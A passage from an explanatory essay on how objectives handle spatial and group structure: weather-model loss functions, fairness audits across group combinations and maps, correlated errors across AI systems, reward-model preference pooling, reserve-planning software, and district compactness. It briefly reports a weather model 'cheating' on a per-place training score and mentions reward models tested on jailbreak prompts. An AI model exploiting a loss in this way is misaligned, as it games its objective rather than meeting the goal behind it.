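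Σ [(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)],

added up over all wavelengths. This is the same quantity as before, so writing it in terms of waves doesn't make it any more sensitive to arrangement. But it shows where the blurring comes from. A model that can't improve c can still shrink the second term by making its waves weaker. Subich and colleagues removed this option by replacing ab with whichever is larger, a² or b²:

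Σ [(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)].

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, halving the strength of the forecast waves from 1 to 0.5 lowers the MSE from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new loss from 1 to 1.25.

They tested the idea by retraining the public version of GraphCast on weather data from 2016 to 2021, starting with forecasts six hours ahead and extending them in stages to three days. This took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year for training a similar model from scratch. They then evaluated the retrained model on data from 2022.

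The model's effective resolution, the shortest wavelength it reproduces realistically, went from 1,250 km to 160 km. The old model's waves become too weak at 1,250 km, whereas the new model's become too strong at 160 km in long-range forecasts. The clearest practical gain was in tropical cyclones. The old model made them too weak, increasingly so the further ahead it forecast. The new model made them about as strong as in ECMWF's analyses of the actual weather and placed them as accurately as the old one did.

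The new loss made short-range rainfall forecasts worse. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain being local and never negative, which makes it hard to describe with waves. They also retrained two copies of GraphCast for the same length of time, one with the ordinary MSE and one with the mean absolute error. They compared all the versions on four weather variables at three ranges, using a point-by-point score for groups of forecasts. The new loss beat the retrained MSE version in ten of the twelve comparisons, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. But the absolute-error version scored best in eight of the twelve, even though it still smoothed out small patterns, so choosing by this score alone would usually favour a blurrier model.

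Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute found a similar trade-off in *FastNet* (2025), where a loss of this kind reduced the blurring in their model but raised its point-by-point error by a few per cent. Part of the difficulty is that each wave extends across the whole map, so it is hard to correct a pattern in one place without affecting others.

Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, replaced the waves with wavelets, which are short ripples confined to one area. They trained three versions of a model with a 1.5 km grid over the UK, one with the MSE, one with a wave-based loss and one with a wavelet loss, and tested them on forecasts for 2023. The wavelet version had the most realistic detail. For forecasts one day ahead, it also had the best fractions skill scores for rain at most thresholds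 and neighbourhood sizes. Its point-by-point error was slightly higher than the MSE version's, particularly for rain, and all three versions underestimated the heaviest downpours.

### A score for each place, but realistic maps

A model that can produce only one forecast has to average the possibilities to get the best MSE. Forecasters often prefer an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one way the weather could develop. A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for a single place is

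CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ average |x − x′|.

Here y is what happened, x is one ensemble member's forecast, and x′ is another's. A lower score is better. The first term measures how far the forecasts are from y, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts differ from each other.

Suppose two towns lie in the path of a weather front that has a 50% chance of arriving. If it arrives, both towns get 10 mm of rain, and if it doesn't, both stay dry. The table shows the scores of three large ensembles.

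| Ensemble | CRPS in each town | Total rain forecast for both towns | CRPS for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the members wet in both towns, half dry in both | 2.5 | 0 or 20 mm | 5 |
| Half wet only in town A, half only in town B | 2.5 | 10 mm | 10 |
| All members have 5 mm in both towns | 5 | 10 mm | 10 |

The blurred ensemble in the last row scores worst in each town, so the CRPS removes the reason to blur. But it gives the same score to the first two ensembles, which differ only in which members have rain in town B, even though anyone worried about floods downstream would want the first.

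In a simulation in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) scored ensembles of eight forecast waves with random positions against a true wave of fixed length. The average CRPS was the same whatever the length of the forecast waves.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on a separate CRPS for each place can produce coherent maps rather than patchy ones. Google DeepMind's model, FGN, takes in the recent weather and 32 random numbers, and produces about 87 million numbers that describe the weather six hours later. It draws another 32 random numbers to create each additional member of the ensemble. The network uses the same 32 numbers, and the same learned rules for responding to them, everywhere on the globe.

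In the example of the two towns, a network that tossed a separate coin for each town would forecast rain in both only a quarter of the time, and each town's score would still be 2.5. If it used one coin and the same rule for both towns, it would forecast rain in both or in neither. Sharing a coin doesn't guarantee this, because a network could in principle learn that heads means rain in one town and sun in the other. Alet and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a guarantee, but they suspect that with so few random numbers, the network's easiest way to score well everywhere is to learn how the weather in different places varies together.

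They compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model whose training explicitly covered joint patterns, on forecasts for 2023.

| Test | FGN's average improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Single places | 6.5% |
| Averages over areas of 120 to 3,828 km | 8.7% |
| Maximum values in the same areas | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, calculated from separate forecasts of its two directions | 4.8% |

Better forecasts for single places also improve forecasts for whole areas, so these figures don't prove that FGN's patterns are more realistic than GenCast's. But they make it unlikely that FGN's patterns are badly wrong, since the second ensemble in the two-town example scores twice as badly as the first on total rain.

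The last stages of FGN's training, in which the model starts later forecasts from its own earlier ones, may also have encouraged realistic maps indirectly, because an incoherent map could cause errors later on. But a score for each place was enough for this network even without those stages. When Alet and colleagues left them out and shrank the network to GenCast's size, it still beat GenCast on more than 90 per cent of the single-place targets and generally did better on the joint tests.

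The result shows that what a system is able to produce can matter as much as its objective. When an objective gives good and bad arrangements the same score, other factors determine which one results. In Florida's wetland market the main factor was the price of land, and in FGN it seems to be the design of the network. The design can favor realistic arrangements without worsening the score only because the CRPS is the same for both. Under the MSE of a single forecast, a realistic map has a higher expected error than a blurred one. Physics-based models still produce sharp maps, because their equations are meant to describe how the atmosphere behaves, but they incur the double penalty as a result.

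### Faults that remain

Some of FGN's maps had faint honeycomb patterns that matched the mesh the network uses for its calculations. Its successor, now in operational use, still has them. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report that the patterns are worst in forecasts of rain and of conditions at weather stations. They say scoring each place separately during training lets the model "cheat" on how places vary together.

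In the station forecasts, one ensemble member can also be warmer or colder than the ensemble average over the entire globe. This bias jumps every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. It seems to be a side effect of using the same random numbers everywhere, which can link places whose weather is unrelated.

How much these faults matter depends on how the forecast is used. Rasp and colleagues found that medians and other statistics for a single place are largely free of them, and that rain forecasts didn't get systematically worse over larger areas. The faults are therefore unlikely to mislead a household checking the chance of rain, but they are more of a concern for an engineer who feeds individual ensemble members into a river model hour by hour.

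ECMWF's ensemble model uses random numbers that differ from place to place, and when it was trained on a point-by-point CRPS, its maps had too much small-scale variation. This fits the explanation of FGN's success, though the two models differ in other ways. Lang and colleagues retrained the ECMWF model with a loss that splits each map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, and scores the two separately. This reduced the excess variation, and the forecasts were just as accurate. ECMWF adopted this loss in the operational version it launched in May 2026. Clare and colleagues report fewer artefacts, although the upgrade included other changes that may have helped.

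Climate modellers have had the same problem. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), a version trained on the point-by-point CRPS alone produced noisy maps, and adding a score for waves suppressed the noise. But too much weight on waves can cause other errors. *HiRO-ACE* (2025) describes a related model that scattered specks of rain over deserts when first trained with 90 per cent of the weight on waves and 10 per cent on individual points. Reversing the weights removed the specks but caused some excess small-scale variation in the stratosphere.

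## Average accuracy and average approval: who bears the errors

Weather models learn from errors averaged over places, and developers usually judge a classifier by errors averaged over people. A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as job applicants to interview or reject, and its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to a minority, and misjudges 100 of them in total. It is 90 per cent accurate whether it misjudges 20 minority applicants and 80 others or all 100 errors fall on the minority. In the second case, it is right about only half of the minority applicants, which is no better than tossing a coin.

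Reporting error rates by group shows who bears the errors, much as measures of horizontal inequality show gaps between ethnic groups that the Gini index misses. But someone has to choose the groups, and a classifier can have the same error rate for every chosen group but a higher one for people who belong to a particular combination of them.

### Fair to each group but not to their combinations

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population in which the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, and a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women and rejects everyone else.

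| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race alone or gender alone finds a 50 per cent acceptance rate in every group. The table's acceptance rates for combinations of race and gender form a checkerboard of high and low values, and averaging over rows or columns hides this pattern.

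Checking every combination soon becomes slow, since ten protected attributes already give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, groups. Kearns and colleagues score each group by

(its share of the population) × |its acceptance rate − the overall acceptance rate|

and search for the group with the highest score. Black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The search turns out to be equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning, which here means finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes slightly better than guessing. A rule such as "Black and female" that predicts rejection also picks out a group with a high rejection rate.

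In the worst case this problem is computationally hard, even for simple combinations of attributes. In practice, standard methods such as logistic regression often find good rules, so an auditor can use them to search. If the search finds a group with a large gap that persists in fresh data, the gap is real, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a group.

The same search can guide training. One program adjusts the classifier and another looks for the group the classifier treats worst, each repeatedly responding to the other. On a dataset about crime in US communities, this roughly equalised false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of 18 attributes could define, and the classifiers still had some predictive value. Ordinary fairness methods seem to need this kind of check. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up experiments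 in which common methods often met their targets for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

Auditors can also miss racial disparities in particular jobs if they only check selection rates across all jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. Under US guidelines, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But 10.6 per cent of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

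### When every system fails the same person

If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, that person can apply to another. Suppose three employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of applicants.

| Whom the tools wrongly reject | Each tool's error rate | Applicants rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 10% | 0% |
| People chosen independently | 10% | 0.1% |
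| The same people | 10% | 10% |

Audits of each tool give the same results in every row. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, can make decisions worse overall even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each decision-maker alone.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures overlap separately from accuracy by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. The ratio is 1 for the independent tools and 10/0.1 = 100 for the identical ones. In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same people's records generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples, although error rates were almost the same. In the census data, the ratio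 was higher for individuals than for racial groups, so even a report broken down by race could miss the overlap. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and image classifiers built on one had less overlap than classifiers trained from scratch.

The errors of commercial systems overlap too. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined eleven datasets, each with predictions from three systems sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The table shows three of the datasets. The independent rate is the product of the three systems' error rates, which is how often all three would be wrong together if their errors were independent.

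| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial emotions (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements to the systems did little for the people whom all of them failed. On average, only 10 per cent of a system's improvement was on cases that both of the other systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of its earlier mistakes. Amazon's system made 303 fewer errors on the WAIMAI data in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but made 78 new errors on cases that the other two already got wrong.

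Large language models' errors overlap in a similar way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models from different companies. Buying from several providers may therefore add less diversity than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point.

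Copies of a single model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. Ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation.

### Shared faults or hard cases?

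Overlapping errors don't prove that systems share a fault. Suppose half of all applicants are easy to judge and half are hard, and each of the three tools wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each tool still has an error rate of 10 per cent. Even if their errors on the hard applicants are independent, all three tools wrongly reject the same 0.4 per cent of applicants (0.5 × 0.2³), four times the rate in the earlier table.

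Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the language-model data, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it simply look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

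Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why the commercial systems fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues calculate that about a quarter of cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average for difficulty alone to explain the overlap. They also found that all three systems failed on some faces whose expression human annotators agreed about. The cause makes no difference to a person whom every system fails, but it affects the remedy. Switching to a different kind of system helps if the existing ones share a fault, but does little if the case is hard for any system.

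### One vendor and 156 employers

The pymetrics data come from real hiring, with 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, the company's models recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten. The average model rejects 41.8 per cent of applicants, so if the decisions were independent, about 0.418¹⁰ of these people, or less than 0.02 per cent, would be rejected from all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* accounts for those differences and finds many more rejections from every position than chance would produce.

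This is partly because applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so one bad session could count against them in many applications. Some employers also used the same model. Real differences between applicants may contribute too, since someone who suits few jobs will often be rejected several times.

The paper compares its results with an earlier study, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and the rejections looked independent. Real differences between applicants could still explain the contrast, because the researchers made the fictitious applicants equally appealing. A simulation in which pymetrics used 495 of its models to assess 939 real applicants is more informative. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so no one in the sample was unsuitable for every position, at least by the company's own standard. But applicants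 would have to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that this doesn't have to leave more people without work. If three people apply for two jobs, one of them misses out whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The runner-up in a shared ranking can still be hired, because the second employer can choose anyone the first didn't hire.

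Kim and colleagues ran simulations that support both sides. They had language models rank 60 résumés and assumed that each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. But when each firm could hire only one person, those hired were more likely to get a job they wanted if all firms used the same model, because they had offers from more firms to choose from.

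The objection holds for the number of people without jobs, but that number is the same whether different people miss out each year or the same people always do. Friedman's mobile and rigid societies differ in this way. The objection also depends on a fixed number of places. One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's, so overlapping errors in medicine increase the number of people who never get a right answer.

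Toups and colleagues tested two skin-cancer models on 656 images. For the darkest skin tones, both models were wrong on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent. For the lightest, this happened 1.5 points less often than independence would predict. Two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but about equally for all skin tones.

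### Errors that cluster on the map

Errors can also be concentrated in one neighbourhood. In *Position*, a paper on spatial fairness, Saxena, Horn and colleagues warn that mortgage and insurance systems treat location as neutral although it correlates with race and national origin.

An auditor can divide the map into areas and compare them, but the result depends on where the boundaries fall, which is known as the modifiable areal unit problem. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier rejects 54 per cent of 52 people overall, but 90 per cent of those in one small cluster. If the auditor cuts the map in half, the half containing the cluster has a rejection rate of 57 per cent, which looks normal. Cutting the map into four strips exposes the cluster if the strips run in one direction,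 but not if they run in the other.

Averaging a fairness measure over many ways of dividing a map can be misleading. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested a measure that averages the variance in approval rates between areas over many grids, where a lower score is meant to be fairer. They made one map on which everyone had a 50 per cent chance of approval and another on which the left half had twice as many approvals as the right. The measure rated the unfair map as fairer, with a score of 0.0431 against 0.0522 for the fair one. This happened because people on the fair map were spread unevenly, so many areas had only a few residents and their approval rates were extreme by chance.

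Sacharidis and colleagues instead adapt a method that epidemiologists use to find disease outbreaks. For each region, the method compares two explanations of the data: a single approval rate for the whole map, or one rate inside the region and another outside. It measures how much better the second explanation fits, and this measure grows with the gap between the two rates and the number of people. Because the method searches many regions, the auditor needs to know how large the best result would be by chance. The version that Lettich and colleagues use estimates this by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes among people and searching again.

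In US loan data with an approval rate of 62 per cent, the older measure flagged a part of Iowa with five applications, all rejected. The probability of that happening by chance is 0.38⁵, or about 0.8 per cent, so it would occur in about eight of every thousand places with five applications. The new method flagged a region in California where the difference was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

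A real cluster isn't proof of discrimination, because neighbouring places tend to be alike for many reasons. *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra, 2021) proposes a filter that removes such patterns before an auditor applies the usual tests. The filter might also remove evidence of geographic bias, such as a lender avoiding a particular district.

An audit by home address could miss unfair treatment linked to the other places where people spend time. Lettich and colleagues describe a lender that approves 40 per cent of people who regularly visit a particular place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. Their method searches for such combinations of places, and it was effective at detecting the unfair treatment in thousands of artificial datasets. Coarse grids were better for finding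 the people affected, and fine grids were better for locating the places.

### How reward models pool disagreement

Chatbot developers also average over people when they train on human preferences. Raters compare two responses and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses raters prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score highly.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B. Richer and poorer raters might both split 60 to 40. Or all the richer raters might prefer A and all the poorer ones B, with richer raters making up 60 per cent of the total. The pooled data are the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same scores.

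Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard method ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that amounts to the share of comparisons each option wins. The method assumes that raters prefer a to b with probability

e^{u(a)} / (e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}),

where u is the score. Leaving aside a small technical adjustment, the scores that fit best are those for which each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, which real datasets only approximate.

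Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, 60 per cent of raters are richer students and 40 per cent are poorer.

| Response | Value to richer students | Value to poorer students | Comparisons won | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 4 | 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
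| Interview tips | 3 | 0 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Pell Grant | 2 | 10 | 40% | 5.2 |

The reward model scores essay tips highest, although the grant has the highest average value. Comparisons record which response each student prefers but not how strongly. If the grant were worth only 1.5 to poorer students, they would make all the same choices, but essay tips would have the highest average. So no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. The standard method does give the right order if disagreement is only random noise of the same kind for every response.

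The winner can also depend on which other options are in the data. Suppose advice on student loans replaces the interview tips, and both groups like it less than the grant, but poorer students prefer it to essay tips and richer students don't. The grant then wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and essay tips win 60 per cent, although nobody has changed their preference between the two. Richer students could reverse this result by pretending to prefer the loan advice to the grant, which would cut the grant's share of wins to 40 per cent.

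### Modelling the spread of views

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects the judgments. The developer can also train the chatbot cautiously by using a score near the bottom of the range.

They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. They gave the reward models pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25 per cent of pairs. One version of the new model did so in 32 per cent when they used its average score, but in 13 per cent when they used the bottom 1 per cent of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent,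 compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

This is good evidence that modelling the spread can reveal a conflict between two goals, but weaker evidence about conflicts between groups of people, which the experiment didn't include. The range of scores would be the same whether richer and poorer raters disagreed with each other or each group was equally divided. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to record who the raters are.

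A developer with those records could score each response by its value to the group that benefits least. In the college example, that value is 2 for the grant and 1 for essay tips, so the grant scores higher. But this rule requires values that are comparable between groups, which choices between two responses don't provide. It can also let a small group with extreme views decide what everyone gets. And it protects only the groups on the developer's list, so poorer students who already have a grant and want essay tips might still lose out.

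### The cost of protecting more groups

Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed to protect groups grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each added attribute doubles the number of groups. This is true of their score, which multiplies a group's gap by its size, so a large gap in a tiny group counts for little. Measuring a small group's own error rate takes more data. Estimating a rate near 50 per cent to within five points takes about 400 people from the group, so if the group makes up 1 per cent of the population, the dataset needs about 40,000.

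Testing many groups also produces false alarms. In the pymetrics data, 17.6 per cent of positions initially failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants, and a correction for the number of tests reduced this to 10.6 per cent. The analysis left out positions where too few applicants had reported their race, so it may have missed real gaps there. Any imperfect classifier is also unfair to the group of people it gets wrong, so auditors have to restrict themselves to groups they can describe without looking at the errors.

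A fairness requirement can't improve the best accuracy possible on the training data, and it lowers that accuracy if the most accurate classifier breaks the requirement. But the loss can be small. In *Referee-Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Locational Fairness*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) adjusted how strongly a model learned from each place. In tests on crop monitoring and traffic safety, the model's performance became more even across places while its overall quality stayed about the same.

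The choice of objective also matters. If a classifier's error rate is 5 per cent for one group and 15 per cent for another, a developer can equalise the rates by raising the first to 15 per cent, which helps nobody. That change brings no improvement if the objective is to minimise the higher of the two rates. But under that objective, a classifier with a 14 per cent error rate for both groups would still score better than the original, even if the first group, whose rate rises by nine percentage points, is much larger than the second, whose rate falls by one.

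## Nature reserves, voting districts and city plans: putting shape into the objective

Auditors use structure-sensitive measures to check existing systems. Conservation planners add such a measure to the objective they optimise, as a structural term. They have done this for more than twenty years with Marxan, a free program that chooses sites for nature reserves. One of its earliest uses was the rezoning of Australia's Great Barrier Reef in 2003–2004.

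### The boundary term in Marxan

The planner divides a region into sites, gives each a cost, and sets a target for every habitat or species, such as 30 per cent of each type of reef. Marxan then looks for the plan with the lowest score. In the notation used here, the formula that Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues (2020) give in the *Marxan User Manual* is

score = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + b Σᵢ Σₕ xᵢ(1 − xₕ)lᵢₕ + Σⱼ FⱼRⱼ(sⱼ/Tⱼ).

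The first term is the total cost, where cᵢ is the cost of site i, and xᵢ is 1 if the plan includes the site and 0 if it doesn't. In the second term, lᵢₕ is the length of the border between sites i and h. The product xᵢ(1 − xₕ) is 1 only if site i is in the plan and site h is out, so the double sum is the length of the boundary around the reserves. The planner chooses b, the weight on this length. The last term is a penalty for missed targets. Tⱼ is the target for habitat or species j, sⱼ is the shortfall (0 if the plan meets the target), Rⱼ is roughly what it would cost to meet the target, and Fⱼ is a factor that the planner sets.

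The boundary length is the sum of neighbour differences from the four-region road example, with each difference multiplied by the length of the shared border. Protected sites have the value 1 and all other sites have the value 0.

Suppose the region is a four-by-four grid, every site has the same habitat, and the target is four sites. The corner sites cost 1 each and the others cost 2. Each site is a square with sides of length 1, and everything outside the grid counts as unprotected.

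| Plan | Cost | Boundary | Score if b = 0.2 | Score if b = 0.4 | Score if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 4 | 16 | **7.2** | 10.4 | 20 |
| Two corners, and a third with the site next to it | 5 | 14 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 19 |
| A row along one edge | 6 | 10 | 8.0 | **10.0** | 16 |
| A two-by-two block in a corner | 7 | 8 | 8.6 | 10.2 | **15** |

The scattered corners are the best choice if b, the weight on boundary length, is below 1/3, the row is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and the block is best above 1/2. The block costs 75 per cent more than the corners but has half the boundary.

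No weight b selects the plan that costs 5, because it beats the four corners only if b is above 1/2 and the row only if b is below 1/4. It could still be the best plan for someone with a budget of 5, since nothing else at that price has a shorter boundary. A planner can find it by setting a limit on cost and then minimising the boundary.

### How planners choose the weight

The weight b converts boundary length into cost, so its value depends on the units. A planner who switches from kilometres to metres has to divide b by 1,000 to get the same plan. Serra-Sogas and colleagues suggest starting with a value at which the longest border counts about as much as the most expensive site. The planner then tries a wide range of weights, plots cost against boundary length, and looks for the point where further compactness starts to cost much more.

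Stewart and Possingham (2005), in *Efficiency, costs and trade-offs in marine reserve system design*, included the reserve boundary in the objective when planning reserves for South Australia's coastal waters. They divided the waters into 3,119 sites, mostly five-kilometre squares, and aimed to protect 20 per cent of each of 102 habitats and other features. With equal costs for all sites and no weight on the boundary, the best plan used 734 sites, including 288 already in reserves. A weight of 0.5 raised the total to 755, or 3 per cent more, which they considered acceptable for a more compact system. A weight of 5 raised it to 917, 25 per cent more than with no weight.

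Compactness did little for the rock lobster fishery. As the weight on compactness rose from 0 to 5, the catch available outside the reserves moved between 1,004 and 1,044 tonnes without a clear trend. The fishery did better when Stewart and Possingham included each site's lobster catch in the site's cost. The chosen plan's estimated loss of catch fell from 307 to 200 tonnes, though it needed about 3 per cent more area and 11 per cent more boundary. Like Florida's flood tax, this change counted a local harm as a cost instead of scoring the spatial pattern.

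Marxan isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, because even 100 sites have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations. It makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. Planners therefore run it many times, and often map how often each site appears in the results. This map doesn't show which sites go together. If any one of ten identical sites would meet a target, each might appear in a tenth of the plans, and none would look important. In South Australia, protecting only the sites that appeared in at least half of 1,000 plans would have missed 67 of the 102 targets.

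Formal methods for choosing a compromise also give different answers. The *Calibrating trade-offs tutorial* for prioritizr, another reserve-planning program, applies four of them to Tasmania. Each resulting plan protects at least 17 per cent of each of 33 vegetation types.

| Plan | Cost of new land | Boundary (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest found | 372 | 2,803 |
| Reference point method | 463 | 2,285 |
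| TOPSIS method | 564 | 2,241 |
| Bend in the curve, judged by eye | 757 | 2,137 |
| Cohon's method | 2,040 | 1,674 |
| Most compact found | 9,772 | 1,289 |

The reference point method balances how well a plan does on each objective, given the best and worst results possible. TOPSIS ranks candidate plans by how close they come to an ideal one, and Cohon's method calculates a weight from the cheapest plan and the most compact one. Of the plans these neutral-sounding methods choose, the most expensive costs more than four times as much as the cheapest. The tutorial concludes that it is difficult to say which plan is best, and recommends using expert knowledge about budgets, management and species' needs.

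The Tasmanian results jump, as those for the small grid do. Raising the weight by a third, from 1,186 to 1,581, increased the cost from 2,392 to 9,738. A planner who tried only a few weights could easily miss the options in between.

### Does the layout of habitat matter to wildlife?

Compact reserves can have practical advantages, but ecologists have argued for decades over whether they also protect more species than scattered reserves of the same total area. If compact reserves don't, planners who pay for compactness to help wildlife might do better to spend the money on more habitat.

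In 2013 the ecologist Lenore Fahrig proposed the habitat amount hypothesis. As *Habitat fragmentation and species diversity in competitive communities* explains, the hypothesis holds that the number of species in a sample plot depends on the total amount of habitat in the surrounding local landscape. Under this hypothesis, the size of the patch containing the plot matters only because the patch is part of that total.

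Saura (2021) argues in *The habitat amount hypothesis predicts that fragmentation poses a threat to biodiversity* that layout can matter even under this hypothesis. Consider a row of eight cells, four of them forest, where the local landscape consists of a cell and its immediate neighbours. If the forest cells are all at one end of the row, they have an average of 2.5 forest cells in their local landscapes, counting themselves. If forest and farmland alternate, they have only 1. The hypothesis then predicts fewer species in each forest plot of the alternating row, although the total area of forest is the same. But if the local landscape is large enough to cover the whole row, every plot has four forest cells in its landscape under either layout, and the hypothesis predicts no difference between them.

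A fragmented landscape can have fewer species in each plot than a large forest but more overall. Ten isolated woods with 20 species each, for example, could together have more species than one large forest if each wood had different species. Gonçalves-Souza, Chase and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Species turnover does not rescue biodiversity in fragmented landscapes*, using data on 4,006 species from 37 studies on six continents. Each study compared plots in a very large forest with plots in several smaller fragments nearby.

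The fragmented landscapes had 13.6 per cent fewer species in individual patches and 12.1 per cent fewer across whole landscapes. The mix of species varied more between fragments than between plots in continuous forest, but not enough to make up for the loss. The fragments were also 22 per cent further apart, and distant places tend to have different species. When Gonçalves-Souza and colleagues compared only the nearest plots, the extra variety disappeared.

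The main difficulty is that the fragmented landscapes also tended to have less forest, so the comparison doesn't hold area fixed. Gonçalves-Souza and colleagues adjusted for the forest cover around the plots and still found an effect of fragmentation. But Fahrig and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2026. According to Martínez Lanfranco (2026), they replaced the two categories of landscape with continuous measures, taken at matching scales, and found no independent evidence that fragmentation mattered. In *Habitat amount control is necessary but not sufficient*, Martínez Lanfranco argues that controlling for the amount of habitat isn't enough to resolve the debate.

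More data of the same kind may not settle it. If nearly all the fragmented landscapes in a dataset have less forest than the continuous ones, the estimated effect of layout depends heavily on how the statistical model adjusts for area. Landscapes with equal amounts of forest in different layouts would be more informative. They should exist, because *Habitat fragmentation can either increase or decrease* (2026) finds that losing habitat doesn't inevitably fragment it. For instance, clearing the smallest of ten woods reduces the number of patches to nine.

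For now, the case for a small boundary weight is stronger than the case for a large one. In South Australia, planners could make the reserve system more compact with 3 per cent more sites, an increase small enough to accept even if the benefit to wildlife is uncertain. Adding 25 per cent more sites would require much more confidence that layout matters, or other good reasons for wanting large reserves.

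### Compact districts that favour a party

Election maps have a similar term for shape. Gerrymandered districts often have long, twisting boundaries that take in some voters and avoid others, so reformers have proposed minimum standards of compactness. A common measure is the Polsby–Popper score,

4π × area / perimeter².

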